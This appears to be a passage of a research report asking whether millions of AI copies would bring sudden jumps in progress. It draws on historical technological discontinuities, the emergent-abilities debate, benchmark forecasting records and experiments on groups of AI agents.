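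Splitting the copies into separate groups might also slow their training very little. On the earlier estimate from OLMo, about 41,000 copies are enough to train at close to the maximum pace, so 50 million could form more than 1,000 such groups. Since their weights would be hard to merge, the groups might have to share their results as text. Outsiders could then see a long quiet period followed by a burst of discoveries when the groups shared their results.

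### Jumps in the history of technology

Many technologies combine ideas from different fields, but this doesn't show how often progress has been abrupt. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for abrupt progress in historical data. Its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions, many from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

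The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the new point clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

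They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, and 39 of these were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them all. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses the likely causes:

| Event | Trend | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 | Unclear |
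| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The same, after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a psychological weapon |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
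| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | More than 100 | New design theory and a valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Rockets could at last fly far enough |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | An unexpected class of material |

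AI Impacts did not sort these events by whether they combined fields, but its descriptions allow a rough count. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, since they applied recent discoveries in physics to explosives. The two telegraph cables combined electrical engineering with work at sea, and the superconductor combined the physics of metals with ceramics, so a generous count is four out of ten. The other six owe more to scale, money, demand or a vehicle finally being able to cover a particular distance. Even the bomb needed a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

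Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Planes and rockets had been improving steadily for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. Grace thinks someone who watched the trend in rocket speed could have predicted the missile's jump. The superconductor is a better example of a real surprise. Physicists understood their theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but within two years of the first ceramic superconductor, the record was around 125 kelvin. Even this jump came with a brief warning, because the first ceramic, in 1986, was only slightly above the trend and the big jump came a year later.

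A jump on one measure often had little practical value at first. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) argues that the first version of a technology is almost always of little use, and then it improves very quickly. Conversely, penicillin was very useful but produced no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths. The printing press mainly changed the growth rate of book production, which went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

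The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the frequencies they found are closer to upper limits than to averages. Twelve of the 38 trends had a large, robust discontinuity, and the average rate was about one per trend per thousand years. At that rate, a given trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade, and we should expect about one per decade across 100 trends. If jumps depend on the amount of progress rather than on time, a country of experts that fitted a century of progress into a decade would produce ten times as many per year. These jumps would still account for only part of the advance, since they made up about 14% of total progress in the trends studied.

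Growth often stayed fast after a jump. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should expect faster progress after a jump rather than wait for the old trend to catch up.

### From people to AI copies

AI copies that keep perfect records would avoid the main drawback of working in separate groups. In the simulation by Derex and colleagues, small groups lose complex knowledge because too few people learn it correctly. *The origins of human cumulative culture* gives a real example of thinly spread knowledge, a BaYaka population in Congo that collectively knew 32 medicinal plants although no individual knew them all. An AI collective could back up everything each group learned, so it could probably divide into many more groups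 than people can before the losses outweighed the gains.

Perfect memory does not stop copies from all choosing the same path, though, and perfect copying may make this more likely. In the simulation, when inventing depended only weakly on variety, small errors in learning helped the united population by pushing some people onto new paths. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that AI agents also imitate one another imperfectly, which slows convergence but can distort information. Agents that share by text would keep some of this useful noise, which copies that average their gradients would lose.

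Working without rest wouldn't help much either. The students' fully connected groups settled on a path because of what they saw, not because they were tired. Copies that think 100 times faster could get stuck 100 times sooner, although they would have more time to notice and start again.

Competition for credit gives scientists a reason to hide unfinished ideas from their rivals. Copies without rivals would have no such reason. But competition also gives scientists a reason to avoid crowded problems, because somebody else will probably solve those first. Derex and colleagues suggest that something similar may have helped the Industrial Revolution, as a politically divided Europe pursued many technologies at once, though they expect that many other factors contributed. Copies that cared only about the collective's success would need another reason to spread out across problems.

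The burden of knowledge also keeps people working on different problems. Magnetic resonance imaging grew out of work by physicists who studied the spin of atomic nuclei in the 1940s. They were not trying to improve medicine, and doctors could not have told them what to look for. A population of AI copies that all knew both fields would have noticed the medical use sooner, but it might also have assigned fewer copies to nuclear spin before anyone knew it had a use.

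## Whether AI abilities have jumped, and how well people predicted them

AI systems have a much shorter record than ships or telegraphs, but it is more relevant to a country of experts. The dispute about jumps began with arithmetic. OpenAI tested GPT-3, a family of language models of different sizes, on simple sums, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported "a significant jump" between the second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, and the largest, with 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives scores for adding three-digit numbers of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. Loss, the models' average error in predicting text, had fallen smoothly with size, with no sign of the jump in arithmetic.

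### Emergent abilities and the reply

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above that level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. The catalogue eventually listed 137 abilities.

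One of their cases shows how people could misread a model's failure. The Word in Context test checks whether a model understands how a word is used in different sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance without that redesign. Anyone who had accepted the developers' explanation would not have expected a larger model of the same type to succeed.

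Schaeffer, a graduate student at Stanford, noticed that the jumps seemed to depend on how researchers marked the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that all-or-nothing marking can make steady progress look sudden. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes a task of L steps with probability:

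success = p^L

The ten-step problems at the start of this report follow this rule. Here is a wider range:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Tasks with all ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A researcher who counted wrong steps would see steady improvement all the way down the table, while one who counted only perfect answers would see almost nothing until about 80%, then a rapid climb. On a test of only 100 tasks, the model at 50% would score exactly zero about nine times in ten, so it would seem to have no ability.

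Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a similar way. Suppose a model gives the most attractive wrong answer a probability of 30%. It scores zero whether it gives the right answer 20% or 29%, but gets full marks at 31%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. When they scored each answer by its number of wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, they found that even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

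Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that the probability of the right answer improved while the score was still flat. But they considered the scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, in which a model chooses among fixed options. They added that the improving probabilities didn't let anyone predict the model size at which a score would rise.

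Berti and colleagues think the reply claims too much. A model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 gets only one symbol wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting symbols may be a poor measure of arithmetic. They also point out that performance on some tasks, including periodic table questions and French-to-English translation, rises sharply even with partial credit. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the reply had fully ruled out emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

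The reply probably explains most of the catalogue, but that doesn't mean forecasters could have predicted the scores. They would have needed to know the accuracy per step, the number of steps and how errors cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. For example, a model with 50% accuracy per step might get every step right in half of the tasks and every step wrong in the other half. It would then complete 50% of ten-step tasks, compared with about 0.1% if its errors were independent.

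### When a scoring artefact matters in practice

All-or-nothing marking is right for some jobs. One false step invalidates a proof, and a payment fails if it reaches the wrong account.

Suppose a person charges $100 for a ten-step job, and running an AI system and checking its answer costs $20. If the AI fails, the customer pays the person as well. At 80% accuracy per step, trying the AI first costs $109 on average, so the customer is better off without it. At 90% the average cost is $85, and at 99% it is $30. Trying the AI first starts to save money at about 85%. If many customers face similar costs, they will switch at about the same time, and AI's effects in the world will jump even though accuracy per step has risen steadily. Someone who tracks the accuracy and the prices could predict roughly when this will happen.

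Where a computer can check the answers, a country of experts could solve problems on which one copy scores close to zero. On a ten-step task with 50% accuracy per step, one attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 independent attempts have about a 62% chance of including a success, and 10,000 are nearly certain to. Anyone able to run that many attempts would therefore have seen the ability before the benchmark score jumped. Repetition would help much less if the copies all fail for the same reason or if only people can check their answers.

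### Abrupt changes inside a model

Small neural networks sometimes learn in jumps that appear even on smooth measures. A network might memorise half of the entries in a table of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, and fail on the rest. After much more training on the same half, it begins to fill in the missing entries correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. According to Berti and colleagues, later experiments produced it on real-world questions that take several steps of reasoning, and other researchers found that it came later when a model also had a lot to memorise.

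*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed for some genuine discontinuities and encouraged researchers to look for them inside models. It follows this approach in small models and reports discontinuous behaviour.

Larger models have shown something similar. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked scores on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, during training. Scores began to improve only once loss fell below a certain value, and the same threshold appeared in two continuous measures, including the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Loss is fairly predictable, so developers who know the threshold for a test can estimate when their next model will reach that threshold, but they can't learn the threshold for a new ability until a model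 has crossed it.

Loss does not always predict ability, either. Berti and colleagues describe two copies of Llama 2, a Meta model, that were trained further on Basque. One was also trained on some English. Both ended with almost the same loss on Basque text, but the copy trained on some English gained eight points on a multiple-choice test within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar gain.

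Zhao and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only the random starting conditions. Near the critical size, each model either learned the task or failed, but the probability of success rose smoothly with size. Suppose the probability is 10% at the first size, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest. A company that trains one model of each size has a 10% chance of seeing its first success at the smallest size, 45% at the middle size and about 41% at the largest. Even if the company knew the probabilities exactly, it couldn't be sure when the first success would come. Developers usually can't afford to train a leading model hundreds of times, so they may see a jump where a large experiment would show a gradual rise in the probability of success.

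That would also explain why surveys of many models find so few sudden jumps. In another study covered by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve. But averages over thousands of models can hide jumps in individual models, which are what developers build and deploy.

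Another experiment in the same survey is directly relevant to pooling. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a much larger collection of web pages. Below a critical share of biographies, a model learned essentially none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Raising the share above that level, or using a larger model, made learning start suddenly. Their explanation is that training uses a model's limited capacity where it reduces loss most, so a small body of knowledge may not be learned until there is capacity to spare.

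If developers retrained a country of experts on transcripts of its own work, one field's findings could stay below such a threshold for several versions, then cross it and become known to every copy. Pooling would then have caused a real jump in ability. Developers could partly foresee the jump because Gu and colleagues give a formula for how the critical share shrinks as models grow. However, Gu and colleagues tested the formula on simple facts and simple reasoning tasks, and nobody knows whether it holds for research findings.

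The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, states that "specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily". It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and whether better methods will make them easier to forecast. Its example is that models suddenly improved at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models, so plotting ability against model size would not have predicted it.

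### A steady index and a test that leapt

Broad measures of AI ability have been much steadier than single tests. On one such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress sped up once. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without such training.

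Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. The test places an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best score among leading models at 0.50% in the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3*, its paper on the March 2026 release. In July, the foundation's page on Claude Opus 5 listed that model at 30.16%. In September, the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the same standard conditions in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The index would have gained about 7 points in those six months at its usual rate.

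An index of many tests can rise steadily while scores on single tests jump, because a single test covers a narrow band of difficulty. If all its problems are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them, and the score rises quickly from near 0% to near 100%. An index averages tests whose scores rise at different times. Suppose an index averages 40 tests, and each month a different one goes from 0% to 100% while the other 39 stay where they are. The index rises by 2.5 points a month, although every test in it jumps. A steady index is therefore good evidence about overall progress but not about any particular ability.

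The ARC-AGI-3 scores also look less erratic when expressed as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They multiplied by 86 in the first four months and by nearly 4 in the next six weeks, so they roughly tripled each month in both periods. Someone who extended the trend in July could have predicted a score of about 65% for early September. Three scores from different models are far too few to establish a law, and the calculation treats the score as a simple success rate. Still, the size of the last step was less surprising than it looked, although no one could have worked out the pace from the March score alone.

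The same model, with identical weights, also scored 99.9% on the same day in September, when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with different surrounding software. That software used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, so the 99.9% can't be used as the end of a trend that began at 0.50%.

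The higher score still reflects a real gain, because users who have that software have a more capable system than users who don't. Such software can reach every copy of a model within hours, whereas new weights take weeks or months to train. If better memory software had a similar effect on a wide range of work, a country of experts could improve in a day, and people who forecast progress from chips and training runs would have no warning. But one test is weak evidence for such a wide effect, and OpenAI may have designed the features with long tasks like this one in mind.

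Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models also gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. But a score can jump without any change in ability if models saw the test questions during training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns may have happened.

### How well the trends predicted what followed

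The index has risen steadily enough that its past trend has predicted later scores reasonably well. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best model should have reached about 166 by September 2026, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra gives its score as 167. The 15-point rate came from data up to December 2025, so the last nine months were a fair test of it. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, but he gave no score to compare with the trend.

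The same method would have done badly from an earlier starting point. A forecaster in April 2024 who extended the old rate of 8 points a year would have expected a gain of about 19 points by September 2026. At 15 points a year, the gain was about 36. The forecast would have been 17 points too low, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. The error would have grown a little every month because the rate of progress had risen, without any single jump.

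METR's measure of task length had a similar problem. It rates each model by the length of programming and research tasks, in the time they take skilled people, that the model can complete half of the time. The usual estimate, based on six years of data, was that this length doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. A year later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Different doubling times would have led to these predictions:

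| Doubling time | Predicted task length after a year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours |
| 89 days | 17 hours |

The seven-month trend gave a prediction almost four times too low, and would have reached 12 hours only in early 2027, about 13 months late. The 89-day figure, METR's own estimate for the period since 2024, would have given a prediction that was too high. Neither of the faster rates is a true forecast, since researchers estimated both from data that included much of that year. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, so a forecaster in early 2025 would have had only a few months of faster progress to work from.

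METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If task length had kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached 48 hours in October. With those tasks, METR could not have told this apart from a jump to 200 hours or a slowdown to 20. Jumps are hardest to detect at the level of ability that matters for a country of experts, because long tasks are expensive to write and people need days or weeks to complete each one for comparison.

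Even before this, the measure was only a rough guide to how useful AI systems were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems it covered completed half of the tasks that took people just over two hours, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The tasks also lacked many of the complications of real projects, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Someone could therefore forecast task length correctly and still misjudge how much work AI would take over.

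### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) to forecast specific results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts in one survey gave AI an even chance of reaching 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026. The best score on that tier was about 5% when it launched in July 2025.

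The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast concerned easier problems and Epoch AI had since corrected errors in the test. Both differences could raise a score. But a system that solves nearly all of the hardest tier very probably exceeds 75% on the easier problems, so the experts' median estimate for that level was more than three years late. One miss doesn't prove that a panel is badly calibrated, since half of outcomes should arrive earlier than a good median. However, the institute considered several results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) and said that recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

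The panels may have predicted the overall pace of progress more accurately. In a pilot study, the institute asked for the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The forecasters put the chance at 18% if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Progress would have to triple in speed to meet that threshold. It has not quite doubled on Epoch AI's index, from 8 to 15 points a year. The index doesn't go back to 2018 and the forecast period isn't over, so this supports the sceptics only provisionally.

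These forecasts were wrong more about timing than about size. FrontierMath scores reached the levels experts predicted, but years earlier. Long-range forecasts of size are much vaguer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, with a plausible range of two to six times. Over five years, that range implies a total gain of anywhere from 32-fold to nearly 7,800-fold. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, worked with the report's writers on four scenarios for 2030, from a halt in progress to AI that matches or exceeds people at cognitive work. It judged all four plausible, a range that is unlikely to be wrong but is too wide to help planners much.

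Errors about which abilities AI will gain are harder to score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight. Later in the year, Genewein and colleagues pointed to hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many with proofs in a form that a computer can check. How much insight these needed is open to argument, but few people reading the list in February would have picked research mathematics as the first entry to be called into question.

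Panels rarely record such errors, because someone has to write each question in advance and name the ability it covers. Forecasters asked when AI will reach 75% on FrontierMath can get the date wrong, but the question already identifies mathematics as an ability to watch. Published track records are therefore least informative about the surprise that believers in a country of experts most often predict, a discovery that nobody thought to ask about.

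## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Most scores that forecasters track come from one AI system working alone. A country of experts would have many agents, so its output would also depend on whether they achieve more working together than separately. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested this with groups of two to 100 agents.

A group of ten agents may outperform a single agent only because it gets ten attempts. Researchers can control for this by giving the single agent the same total budget, or by comparing the group with ten agents that work separately.

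### Four agents on six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups of up to four. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement. Agents in an independent group never talk, and a program simply joins their outputs together. In a centralized group, a coordinator divides up the work and checks the results. Agents can also debate as equals, or combine a coordinator with some direct contact (a hybrid group). The last two columns give the change relative to one agent's success rate:

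| Test | Work | One agent succeeds | Independent group | Group with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on websites | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
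| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

A coordinator raised the success rate in finance from 35% to 63%. In planning, the success rate fell from 57% to 17% when agents worked without communicating. Debate gave the best results on website tasks (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). The average change across all six tests and all four kinds of group was −0.3%.

The agents' records show why the results for finance and planning differed so much. A group assessing a merger can have one agent read the news, another read the company's official filings and a third work out the effect on operations. A single agent did these jobs one after another and covered each thinly. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks and finished. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do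 the crafting, although only the crafting was needed. Each step in a planning task like this depends on the one before, and the agents in the group put effort into messaging each other that a single agent put into the task.

Kim and colleagues also report that groups of agents working independently amplify errors 17-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for groups with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent.

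### How much the formula predicts

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict success from the model, the task and the way the agents coordinated. On held-out configurations, it accounted for 37% of the variation, or 41% with a measure of model ability taken from the same six tests. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounted for 36%, and detailed measurements of coordination added about one percentage point.

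The formula was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six tests, so this doesn't show that the formula would work well for a new kind of work.

The formula implies, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. Planning and software fit the rule, but office work fits it less well, because debating agents improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. If the rule held for a country of experts, its members would gain little from working together on most tasks that people now set, because they would succeed at them alone. They would presumably take on harder tasks, where their success rate might again be low enough for extra agents to help.

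Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same maximum number of rounds, but the groups used more computation. They report overheads of 58% for independent groups, 263% for debate, 285% with a coordinator and 515% for the hybrid. At the average overhead, a group with a coordinator would use nearly four times as much computation as a single agent to succeed 1.8 times as often in finance. Someone with a limited budget might do better to run single agents on more tasks.

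### Adding agents to one conversation

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested every group size from one to eight agents. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, but their prompts gave them different personalities, beliefs and fields of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation, and then the first agent wrote the answer.

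With models of 7 or 8 billion weights, accuracy fell as the group grew. With models ten times larger, it usually rose to a peak and then declined. Longer conversations alone might have caused the decline, so Li and colleagues added neutral filler to give every group the same amount of text, but the pattern remained. On abstract algebra, the larger Qwen model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

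Those percentages come from 17 questions, each asked three times, for a total of 51 answers. The group of four gave only six more correct answers than the pair and four more than the group of eight, so the best group size is uncertain. The decline has better support, because the larger Llama model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. In the biggest groups, answers sometimes became more consistent between runs because the agents were consistently wrong, so consistency was a poor sign of accuracy.

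Conversations between agents also use more tokens as the group grows. When every agent reads what all the others wrote, doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of tokens, as Li and colleagues observed. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of one to 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight members and then rose, while the total kept rising. The study measured tokens, not the quality of the applications, so it doesn't show that eight is the best group size.

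Eight agents form 28 pairs, 32 form 496, and 50 million form about 1.25 quadrillion. The members of a country of experts could not all join one conversation, however fast they read. The country would have to restrict who talks to whom, and how it did so would matter more as the population grew.

### When agents make the same mistakes

Copies of a model also tend to be wrong about the same things, and statisticians have a standard formula for the effect of such correlated errors. Suppose N agents estimate the yield of a chemical reaction and someone averages their estimates. Each estimate has variance v, and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the average is then:

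v / N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be v / N. The average of N correlated estimates is therefore only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

At r = 0.2, the effective number of agents is about 4.8 for 100 agents (100 / 20.8) and about 5 for 10,000 agents (10,000 / 2,000.8). It never exceeds 1 / r, however many agents join.

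| Correlation of errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Once a group is large, making its members less alike helps far more than adding members. Reducing the correlation from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the limit from 5 to 20, while increasing the group from 10,000 agents to 50 million doesn't change the limit.

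The formula applies to averaging agents' answers and, less directly, to voting. It does not limit a search in which a computer can recognise a correct answer. Suppose that no copy can solve half of a set of problems, and that each attempt at a problem in the other half has a 20% chance of success. A single copy solves 10% of the set on average. Because all the copies fail on the same half, the correlation between their successes is 0.11, and by the formula any number of copies counts as at most nine independent ones. Yet if a program can check answers, ten copies solve about 45% of the set and 100 copies solve almost 50%. Even fifty million copies would not exceed 50%, because none of them can solve the remaining problems.

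### A law for how groups come to agree

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, started from the same formula but allowed the correlation to change with the size of the group. Their title refers to Max Ringelmann's finding that people who pull on a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. They assumed that correlation falls as a power of the group's size:

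r = c × N^(−β)

Putting this into the standard formula gives their own law:

effective number = N / (1 + c × (N − 1) × N^(−β))

When β is 0, the correlation is fixed and the effective number can't exceed 1 / c. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing but more and more slowly, roughly as N^β / c. When β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

The experiments used groups of up to 30 agents, mainly running a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing what the others had written. The effective number here describes how varied the answers were. On hard arithmetic word problems, 30 agents that didn't see each other's answers had an effective number of about six, with β near 0.25. After debate, the effective number was only 1.8, and β fell to about zero. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the ceiling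 on the effective number after debate was about 1.2.

Extrapolated to 50 million agents, these two values of β give very different results. The agents would count as roughly 200 to 250 without peers, but still as 1.8 with debate. That population is more than a million times the size of the largest group tested, so the extrapolation illustrates the law and is not a forecast.

Low variety isn't always bad, since thirty agents who all give the correct answer also count as one by this measure. Agents did learn from one another on the arithmetic problems, where more switched from wrong answers to right ones than from right to wrong, for a net gain of 8 percentage points. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how much agents varied in whether they were right or wrong, and found that this variety had a fixed ceiling on the arithmetic problems under every condition, even without debate.

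Most of the gain in accuracy came from looking at a problem twice rather than from the peers' ideas. In one control, the program showed each agent its own earlier answer as if a peer had written it. This raised accuracy by up to 18 points and came within three points of real debate. On the arithmetic problems, showing agents answers to unrelated questions worked about as well as self-correction. Of the changes tested, only mixing models from three families raised the upper limit on accuracy.

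### Ten teams of ten

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained a result more favourable to cooperation in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They chose 12 long tasks in which a program can score every attempt, such as writing faster code for chips, completing formal proofs and tracing groundwater pollution. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and usually had 12 hours each. Teammates could post and read notes on a shared forum at any time, but had no manager or fixed roles. A team's score was that of its best submission.

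With a budget of 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. Scores on different rows use different scales:

| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Completing formal proofs | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying points in a network | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Tracing groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Speeding up one chip program | 11.8 | 16.5 |
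| Placing advertisements | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Generating text with a single chip program | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Averaged over the 12 tasks, teams outscored separate agents by 10% with a budget of ten agents and by 27% with 100. The separate agents' scores levelled off early, with 50 agents achieving between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 did. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the teams' scores about twice as much as it raised the separate agents' scores.

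Wang and colleagues explain this by a short formula for the best of n attempts:

expected best = average score + spread × a(n)

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores. The factor a(n) is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100, if scores follow a normal distribution. On the network task, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The measured best scores were 81.5 for the separate agents and 95.1 for the teams. The teams' higher average raised their best score by more than having a tenth as many attempts lowered it.

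On this task, it took between 50 and 100 separate agents to match an average team of ten, so sharing cut the computation needed by at least a factor of five. But a team of two did no better after six hours than the better of two separate agents, so the benefit of sharing appeared only in larger teams. Doubling the time given to single agents from six hours to twelve raised their average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, which suggests that running these agents twice as fast would have added little.

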